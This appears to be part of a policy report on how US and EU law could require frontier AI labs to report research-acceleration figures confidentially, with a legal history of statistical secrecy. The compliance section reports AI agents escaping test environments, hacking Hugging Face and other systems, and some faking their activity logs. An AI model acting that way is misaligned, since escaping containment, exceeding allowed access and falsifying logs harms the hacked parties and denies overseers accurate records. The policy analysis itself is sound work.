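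For acceleration, the most important difference between New York's law and California's is probably the new New York office's power to make rules, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes. Labs write their own summaries under California's law, and these may be impossible to compare. New York's office might be able to prescribe what a summary contains without a new statute, although nobody has yet tested whether its power covers research metrics.

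Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and keep technical documentation that the office can request. The documentation includes the compute and time used for training.

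The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework, and a report on each model by the time it puts that model on the market. It updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, is five days.

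The model report should describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to direct reporting on AI research. But a description is enough, so a lab could comply by writing that its engineers use the model to write training code and check results. The AI Office would then know that AI was helping, but not whether research had sped up by 10% or 100%.

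A more serious gap is that most of the duties apply only once a company puts a model on the EU market, and the act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Its explanatory recitals also say that the duties shouldn't apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's debatable whether research on the next commercial model is "purely internal". If it is, a lab could use a new model in its research for months before the EU was entitled to a report on it.

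Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else applying the act to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, secure it properly, and delete it when they no longer need it. Exceptions include those in EU trade-secrets law, which protects some disclosures of wrongdoing. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article explicitly protects the conduct of inspections, investigations and audits. It limits who can see a lab's data, but it doesn't stop the Commission from using that data to enforce the act against the lab.

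Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its information requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers. It can evaluate a model itself, including through its source code, and can require a company to restrict or withdraw it. An information request must state its purpose and relate to compliance with the act, so the Commission probably couldn't run a general survey of research speed. It might still be able to request acceleration figures from one company if they were relevant to the risks of a particular model.

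| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Labs above $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Providers of models above $10^{25}$ operations |
| What they report about internal use | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | As in California | For Code signatories, how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate others |
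| How often | Every three months, or on the lab's own schedule | As in California | By market launch, then usually every six months for top models |
| To whom | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Secrecy | Need-to-know access, no public-records requests | Confidential submission | Article 78 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
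| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Acceleration metric | None | None | None |

### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government briefly had its own mandatory reporting. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence and includes a secrecy clause. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who owned the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

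Commerce ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify the department of any training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations that they had carried out or planned to carry out within six months. The same would have applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second and fast enough internal networking. (At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would finish a $10^{26}$-operation run in about 12 days.) Commerce would then have sent the companies questions to answer within 30 days. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Under the Defense Production Act, wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

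The rule wouldn't have measured acceleration either, since it included no questions about how much of the research AI was doing. But the quarterly filings would have helped the government work out how fast training compute was growing, which Cotra's estimate of software progress depends on. The six-month forecasts would also have given it early warning of the largest training runs.

Confidentiality was an issue from the start. Critics of the order complained that it forced companies to hand over trade secrets, and that a law about defence supplies was unsuited to overseeing software. In the proposed rule, Commerce invited comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the answers securely.

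President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finalised the rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the new administration's approach as a sharp departure, centred on beating China in AI and removing regulation that it considered burdensome. Because the reporting duty rested on one president's order, the next president could cancel it before Commerce had collected enough reports to show a trend.

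### The White House Accord and three bills

Federal oversight has since returned in voluntary form. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration did not publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president in September, a group of advocates urged him to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. They had a point, because outsiders can't tell whether the government is asking about acceleration if its questions are secret. The questions can be public while a lab's answers stay secret, as with the 2024 proposal.

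On 29 September companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines is for sending figures to the government, and the commitments are voluntary, so missing a deadline would not break the law. The auditors might eventually be able to check a lab's acceleration figures, if someone asked the lab for them.

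Congress has three main proposals, none of which is law. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold as California and counts later modifications of a model as well as its original training, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan took the bill from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. By December Trahan had revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

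All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Like the EU's model report, that approval could come months after the lab began using the model internally.

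The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government couldn't enforce such a limit without some way to measure that growth, so the draft would push officials towards collecting something like an acceleration multiplier. On-site evaluators might also see the figures without the lab having to file them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

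A regulator that can block models would find it hard to promise labs that it would use their figures only for statistics.

### Compliance so far

There is no public count of the summaries California has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a confidential channel for internal-use summaries and incident reports. But at a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

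In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. A Cal OES official told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. LawAI, which studies AI law, explains why that is at least arguable. Three of the law's four incident categories require deaths, injuries or other catastrophic harm, which didn't occur. The breach may meet some conditions of the fourth category, deception, but it would have to meet all of them, including a material increase in catastrophic risk.

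The public instead learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators it invited. Mission Local reports that the investigators could look at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. It also reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't.

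The clearest public allegation of a violation came in February. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. If the group was right, OpenAI broke the rule that a lab must follow its own framework. The allegation does not concern the confidential summaries, which no outside group can check.

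California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance through its practices, a much older kind of claim than anything in SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found. There is no public record of any penalty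 under SB 53 itself.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the exemption could also cover much of the internal research that acceleration figures would describe.

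The incidents have changed some positions. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

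On 18 November, California published recommendations that include mandatory independent testing, broader incident reporting, transparency into automated AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the legislature would have to decide which figures labs must report and who may see them.

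## Which US laws could keep the reports secret?

Several federal laws could keep a lab's report out of public view, and some would also stop officials from using it against the lab. Congress wrote each for another purpose, such as protecting census returns or reports of cyberattacks, so the secrecy an agency can promise depends heavily on which law it uses to collect the data.

### What FOIA makes public

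The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone, including a journalist or a rival lab, ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must hand over the records, except for parts covered by one of nine exemptions. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency has to justify the refusal to a judge. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress, the courts, state governments or most private organisations. It therefore doesn't cover METR's own notes on Anthropic, but it would cover a copy held by the Commerce Department.

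Businesses rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and other business or financial information that an agency has "obtained from a person" and that is "privileged or confidential". The act doesn't define "confidential". *Food Marketing Institute*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a test that courts increasingly used from 1974. If a company had to supply the information, the test protected it only if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm.

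The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) rejected the competitive-harm test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Its witnesses testified that retailers estimate their rivals' sales when choosing sites for new shops, and that the real figures would make those estimates much more accurate. The trial judge agreed that release could do some competitive harm, but not that the harm would be "substantial", and ordered the department to release the data.

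The Supreme Court reversed that result. It held that commercial information is confidential "at least" when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required, because the government had long promised the shops secrecy.

### What a lab would have to prove

If a rival requested a lab's acceleration multiplier, the agency would have to justify keeping it secret, but most of the evidence would come from the lab.

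The multiplier has to be commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. A measure of how fast a business's research is moving should count as commercial. But the multiplier might not count as "obtained from a person" if the agency calculated it from the lab's efficiency figures, because the result would then be partly the government's own work. Courts have sometimes protected such calculations when a reader could use them to work out the company's data. The multiplier would be more likely to qualify if the lab filed it directly.

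The lab would then have to show that it keeps the figure private. In the food-stamp case, witnesses testified that only small groups of employees could usually see the sales data, and a lab could produce similar evidence from its access controls. Although Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about 2 for its multiplier, it could still argue that an exact quarterly figure is a different kind of information from an outsider's rough estimate. A lab that announced its multiplier in good quarters and hid it in bad ones would have a weaker case. The assurance of privacy is easier to get, since the agency can print it on the form.

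Harm also still matters because Congress amended FOIA in 2016, after the newspaper had made its request. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the interest Exemption 4 protects is the company's own commercial or financial interest. A lab should therefore be ready to explain how a rival would use the number. That is easy for the distribution of compute, which could reveal a coming training run, but harder for a multiplier alone, which reveals no technique.

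### Exemption 3 and advance notice

A lab would prefer Exemption 3, which applies when another statute requires secrecy. That statute must leave officials no discretion to release the material, set particular criteria for withholding it, or refer to particular types of material to be withheld. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also explicitly cite the Exemption 3 paragraph of FOIA. The agency then only has to show that the statute qualifies and covers the record, and the lab doesn't have to prove harm.

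Companies usually get a warning before an agency releases their data. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to notify a company when someone requests information that the company has marked as confidential, or whose release the agency has reason to think could cause the company substantial competitive harm. The company then gets time to object. If the agency decides to release the data anyway, it must explain why in writing and give a release date, so that the company can go to court first.

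The food-stamp case shows why notice matters. The Department of Agriculture lost at trial and chose not to appeal, but it told the retailers, and their trade association took the case to the Supreme Court. A lab could likewise have to defend the secrecy of its reports itself if an agency stopped doing so. The notice rule is less secure than a statute because it comes from an executive order, which a president can revoke.

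### The Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. The newspaper argued in the Supreme Court that a win for the retailers would therefore only restore the government's discretion. The government had to promise not to release the data voluntarily.

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18, removes much of that discretion by making it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose certain business information unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". The protected information includes trade secrets, processes, operations and expenditures, so the act would probably cover a multiplier and almost certainly a breakdown of research spending. An offender faces up to a year in prison, a fine and the loss of their job. The act is in force and has no expiry date.

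Chrysler, a government contractor, had to file reports on its employment of women and minorities, and it sued when an agency proposed to release them. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a company can't sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but can use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, to ask a court to review the agency's decision. Lawyers call a suit of this kind a reverse-FOIA suit.

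The Court also ruled that an agency's rule can authorise a disclosure only if it rests on power that Congress has granted, so an internal rule alone isn't enough. Appeals courts have since read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least the information that Exemption 4 covers, so an agency usually has to withhold what Exemption 4 lets it withhold. A regulator with suitable rulemaking powers could still create an exception later.

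The act punishes disclosure but does not limit how the government uses the information. An official could read a lab's multiplier, tell nobody outside the government, and use it to draft an order against the lab.

### The two statistics laws

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) limits how an agency can use data it collects under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. Under the Act's current text, in the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection*, the agency may use the data only to describe groups. It can't disclose identifiable data for any other use without the lab's informed consent and the agency head's approval. Congress states in its findings that, in any agency action, such data "will not be used against" the people or organisations that supplied it.

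An employee or agent who wilfully breaks the rule commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. This penalty was still in the U.S. Code as of 31 August 2026.

The U.S. Code (2024) makes two exceptions to the pledge. The agency may give a filing to law enforcement to prosecute the company for submitting false statistics. Congress also keeps its power to obtain data for a statistical purpose, including oversight of the agency's statistical work. That power would cover a committee that wanted to compare progress across the industry, but probably not one that wanted to question a single lab about its multiplier. The second committee might still claim the data under its general powers.

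It is slightly unclear whether CIPSEA still qualifies as a secrecy statute under FOIA's Exemption 3. Congress passed the act in 2002 and replaced it with the current version in January 2019. By then, new secrecy statutes had to cite Exemption 3, and CIPSEA's confidentiality section does not. A court might treat the section as a continuation of the 2002 law, but a requester could argue that it no longer qualifies. Either way, Exemption 4 should protect most of a lab's figures.

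A more practical weakness is that CIPSEA gives an agency no power to demand answers. Also, only a designated statistical agency may appoint outside agents to work on the data. The White House budget office makes these designations, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, doesn't have one.

The Census law is older and in some ways stronger. Section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code bars using a company's data for anything but the statistical purpose for which the company supplied it, publishing anything that identifies the company, and letting anyone but sworn staff inspect individual reports. In 1962 Congress extended the protection to copies that companies keep. No court can order a lab to produce its copy of a census report, and nobody can use that copy as evidence without the lab's consent. The Supreme Court confirmed in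 *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) that section 9 qualifies under Exemption 3.

A leak carries up to five years in prison or a $5,000 fine under the U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of information*, and a general sentencing law raises the maximum fine to $250,000. The offence explicitly covers former employees ("being or having been"), but CIPSEA's penalty clause has no equivalent wording.

The Census Bureau can also make a business survey compulsory, but the statutory fine for refusing is $500, which would not deter a company that spends billions on computing. The bureau's power to run compulsory surveys is also tied to the topics of its economic censuses. It already asks companies about research spending, so capital share would fit, but a multiplier based on benchmark scores would be harder to justify.

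### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its 2024 pilot survey, gives the government much more power over the company. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no other agency has adequate data. The second requirement would be easy to meet for research acceleration, since no agency is known to have data on it.

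If a lab asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose its answers unless the president determines that withholding them is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The statute sets no test for that determination and doesn't require notice to the company. A president who wanted to prove that American labs were ahead of China's, or to justify slowing them down, could try to use this exception to publish a lab's multiplier.

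Section 705 also leaves officials free to use the figures for regulation, but it is less clear whether they may pass them to another agency. A 1953 clause, since repealed, expressly restricted disclosure of certain price-control records to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The remaining clause doesn't mention other agencies, Congress or the Justice Department. A lab would therefore have good reason to assume that officials could share its filing within the government.

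Section 705 is in force as of 5 December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions with no expiry date, and section 705 isn't among them. The act's authority ran out on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't extend it until November. A second extension lasted until 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December as part of a stopgap funding bill, which became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

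Congress may well renew the Defense Production Act. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the administration was still using the act in October to raise fuel production. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend it by five years. But an agency can't build a dependable quarterly series on a law that has needed three extensions in under a year.

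If the act lapsed, it is unclear whether filings the government already holds would stay protected. Section 705 lets the president use its information-gathering powers for two years after the act ends, but the section is also listed among the provisions that end, which seems to contradict this. The secrecy clause has no two-year extension of its own, so if an official leaked a filing after a lapse, prosecutors might have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act.

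### The two infrastructure laws

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 encourages companies to tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and computer networks. If a company submits the information voluntarily, with a written statement that it expects secrecy, FOIA and state records laws don't apply to it. If the company acted in good faith, no one, including the government, may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials may use it to investigate a crime, and may give it to Congress. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal. The act is still in force and has no expiry date.

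This protection would disappear if the government made filing compulsory, because the act covers only voluntary submissions. It also covers only information related to the security of critical infrastructure. A report that an AI agent had planted a backdoor in software used by hospitals might qualify, but a reported research acceleration multiplier of 2 almost certainly wouldn't.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 requires infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security.

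The most useful part of CIRCIA, as a model for AI reporting, is its limit on how regulators can use reports. Federal, state and local authorities generally may not use information they get solely from a company's report to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. This ban does not apply if a regulator lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Regulators may also use the reports to help write general cybersecurity rules. A company gets less protection if it fails to report and CISA has to subpoena the information, because the agency may then pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors.

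CIRCIA also exempts the reports from FOIA under Exemption 3. It keeps the reports, and any documents a company creates solely to prepare them, out of court proceedings. It has no criminal penalty for leaks, so that penalty would have to come from the Trade Secrets Act.

CIRCIA is in force, but its reporting duty isn't, because it depends on a rule that CISA hasn't finished. The legal deadline for that rule was autumn 2025, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule there on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, no company has had to file under it. A new AI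 reporting law that left the details to a later rule could be delayed as long.

### The six laws compared

The table covers identifiable data that the government holds. "Congress" means a committee acting within its powers. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and courts have generally been reluctant to read other secrecy laws as binding Congress unless those laws clearly do so.

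| Law | Who may see the data | Can officials use it to regulate the lab? | Can FOIA, a subpoena or Congress reach it? | Maximum penalty for a leak | Must the lab answer? | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Anyone to whom disclosure is "authorized by law" | Yes | FOIA: rarely. Subpoena: yes, by court order. Congress: yes | 1 year, a fine and dismissal | No | Yes |
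| CIPSEA | Agency staff and designated agents, for statistics | No, except to prosecute false answers | FOIA: probably not. Subpoena: not for non-statistical use. Congress: for statistical purposes | 5 years and $250,000 | Only if another law requires it | Yes |
| Census law | Sworn staff | No, except to prosecute breaches of the census law | FOIA: no. Subpoena: no, even for the lab's own copy. Congress: no exception in section 9 | 5 years and $5,000, or more under general sentencing law | Yes, if the survey is compulsory | Yes |
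| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Officials, with no list of who | Yes | FOIA: probably not, unless the president permits release. Subpoena: no stated immunity. Congress: no stated bar | 1 year and $10,000 | Yes | Yes, until 11 December |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | Officials who protect infrastructure | Not directly in a civil case, but yes in a criminal one | FOIA: no. Civil subpoena: no direct use. Congress: yes | 1 year, a fine and dismissal | No | Yes |
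| CIRCIA | Federal agencies, for listed cybersecurity and safety purposes | Generally no, unless CISA had to subpoena it | FOIA: no. Civil subpoena: no. Congress: no stated bar | None of its own | Yes, once the rule takes effect | Statute yes, reporting duty no |

### One multiplier under two laws

Suppose a lab tells investors that its research is going "somewhat faster", then calculates a multiplier of 2.4 for the last quarter. Its filing would be treated very differently under CIPSEA than under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, assuming Congress renews that Act.

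Under CIPSEA alone, the lab could decline to answer. If it answered, statisticians could publish an average of the 2.4 and other labs' figures, provided nobody could work out the lab's own number from it. An official deciding whether to restrict the lab couldn't see the 2.4, however alarming it was, and a statistician who passed it on would risk five years in prison.

Under section 705, the lab would have to answer, and the same official could read the figure on the day it arrived. Within the inquiry's defined purpose, the official could then demand the calculations behind it, inspect the lab's records and question its researchers under oath. The president could publish the 2.4 figure after determining that secrecy was harming national defence. Anyone who leaked it would face one year in prison instead of five.

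A lab that reported 2.4 in its filing but told investors "somewhat faster" might interest the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. CIPSEA would stop the statisticians from giving the commission the filing. Its exception for false answers wouldn't apply, because the lab told the truth in the filing and may have misled only its investors. Section 705 doesn't bar sharing between agencies as clearly.

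A rival's FOIA request would probably fail under both laws, but neither law would stop a court from ordering the lab to produce the internal spreadsheet it used to calculate the 2.4. Even the Census law protects only a retained copy of the report, so a litigant who knew what to ask for could often get the same facts from the lab's ordinary records.

### What a new law would have to add

The Census law comes closest to a compulsory statistical survey of the labs. It provides strong secrecy and some power to compel answers, but the fine for refusing is trivial and officials have no way to act on an alarming figure. Section 705 lets officials act but provides much weaker secrecy. No single existing statute requires labs to report research acceleration, lets AI specialists examine the figures, and sets out in advance when the government may use a lab's answer against it.

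A law that did all this would need to settle several points in its text:

- It would have to name the companies and the figures, including the baseline period for the multiplier. A penalty for refusing should be large enough to matter to a lab, perhaps a percentage of revenue.
- Congress would have to choose between a statistical purpose and a wider one. If it wanted officials to be able to act on a filing in an emergency, the law should define the emergency and say who can declare it. An agency can't honestly promise a purely statistical use and keep that option.
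- The secrecy clause should cite Exemption 3. It should also cover any copy that the agency sends to a state, which might otherwise have to release it under its own records law.
- Labs would want the Census law's immunity for retained copies, and CIRCIA's for documents created solely to prepare a filing. Extending this to ordinary research records would go too far, because a lab could then hide evidence from a court by attaching it to a filing.
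- Access for Congress needs its own rule, such as closed sessions for named committees. Even this has limits. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a member could read a multiplier into the record.
- The leak penalty should cover contractors and former staff as well as current employees.
- A right to notice before release, and to challenge that release in court, would be safer in the statute than in an executive order.
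- Secrecy should outlast the power to collect. Congress might reasonably let the survey expire after five years, but a lab's old compute plans could still be useful to a rival after that.

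## Could the government act on figures it had promised to keep confidential?

The Census law and CIPSEA would stop statisticians from warning a regulator about a lab that reported a multiplier of 5. A law that let officials act on the figure would fix this, but it would also give the lab a reason to report 3, or to define its multiplier so that it came to 3.

A regulator with its own power to inspect the lab could still discover the same fact in some other way, despite the secrecy. But the government would lose the tip-off, so the regulator would have to choose which lab to inspect without knowing that anything had changed. American officials have argued for more than a century about whether secrecy is worth that loss.

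### The wartime census

In 1909, Congress barred the Census Bureau from using a company's answers for anything but statistics. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces the idea to late nineteenth-century statisticians, who thought companies wouldn't answer honestly if tax collectors or regulators could read the replies.

The Second War Powers Act suspended the rule in March 1942. It let the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, give any agency its records for use in the war. The act covered records "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, so it applied to answers people and companies had already given under the earlier promise of confidentiality. Agencies made at least 31 requests for business data in roughly the first three months. Most of the documented disclosures seem to have served war planning and procurement,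 and companies apparently accepted them.

The effects on Japanese Americans were much worse. The bureau released block-by-block data that showed officials where they lived in seven western and southern states, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. In 1943 it also gave the Treasury Department a list of everyone of Japanese ancestry recorded in the Washington, D.C., area in the 1940 census. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, says this took only seven days. The Secret Service wanted the list to investigate threats against President Roosevelt. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that the investigation began after one man was said to have talked of killing Roosevelt, but he was already in a mental hospital.

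The block data did not name anyone, so a rule that protected only identifiable answers would not have stopped its release. A government could likewise use an industry average to justify restrictions on every AI lab without exposing any lab's answer.

The bureau's director, William Lane Austin, had resisted an earlier FBI proposal to open census records to intelligence agencies. The administration forced him to retire in 1941, and his successor revived the idea within days of taking office. When the wartime power lapsed in 1947, the old rule came back into force.

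### Oil companies and St. Regis Paper

A second law from 1942, the Federal Reports Act, outlasted the war. It allowed one agency to pass confidential answers to another that had its own power, backed by criminal penalties, to collect them. Statisticians understood this as a way to avoid sending companies the same questions twice. The Justice Department argued that it qualified because it could obtain subpoenas.

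In 1957, while investigating price-fixing after the Suez crisis, the department asked the Bureau of Mines for its oil-company files. Companies had supplied the data voluntarily, on a form that let them tick a box to refuse disclosure to anyone but defence agencies. The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, objected that a few companies accounted for so much of the production that losing one large respondent would make the statistics worthless. His superiors backed him at first but gave way that September. Losing one large respondent would also make a survey of AI labs worthless.

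Peyton Stapp, an official in the president's budget office, feared that companies would stop answering other surveys if they found out. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better," he wrote. A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies in 1958, but a judge acquitted them less than two weeks into the trial. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the files played any part in the trial.

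The Census Bureau had a stronger statute and held out longer. When Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff asked for manufacturers' census returns, bureau official Ed Goldfield refused. He suggested that they send the companies a copy of the census form with the FTC's name on it. Goldfield later recalled them replying that companies would answer the FTC less honestly. They wanted the census returns because the companies had filled them in without expecting them to be used as evidence.

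The FTC then demanded the copies that companies had kept. St. Regis Paper, which it was investigating over acquisitions, refused to hand over its copies and risked a penalty of $100 a day. The FTC won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court (*St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*, 1961). The majority read the census law as restricting only the officials who received the reports, not a company's own copy. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, accused the government of "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise".

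The damage had started before the ruling. In June 1961 the census director, Richard Scammon, told the Justice Department that reports from some of the largest companies were missing from a few of the bureau's basic series, and he blamed the lawsuits. Scammon had a reason to emphasise the harm because he was trying to stop the subpoenas, but missing reports are at least easy to count.

Within a year, in October 1962, Congress sided with the statisticians and amended the law to make the companies' copies immune from legal process. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, had proposed opening the original returns to antitrust enforcers as well. He said that law enforcement shouldn't be a game of "blind man's buff" between departments of the same government.

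### The dispute over energy data

The 1962 fix covered only census reports. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects statistics from energy companies, had to give their answers to other agencies on request. In *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), oil companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether antitrust enforcers should receive these answers, but the Court declined to hear the case. Justice Lewis Powell, who wanted to hear it, noted that the EIA made 27 companies answer 7,200 requests for data, covering almost every aspect of their finances. He feared that this data collection would become "a blanket discovery authority" for prosecutors, without the usual legal safeguards.

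About a decade later, the EIA tried to refuse. Heating-oil prices had jumped in December 1989, and the Gulf crisis then pushed up oil prices again. The Justice Department opened a price-fixing investigation and asked for individual companies' data. The EIA said its figures were for statistics, and the department closed the investigation without them. But the department later reopened the question and decided in March 1991 that the EIA had to release company data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use, including law enforcement. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the EIA's website stated this policy until 2005.

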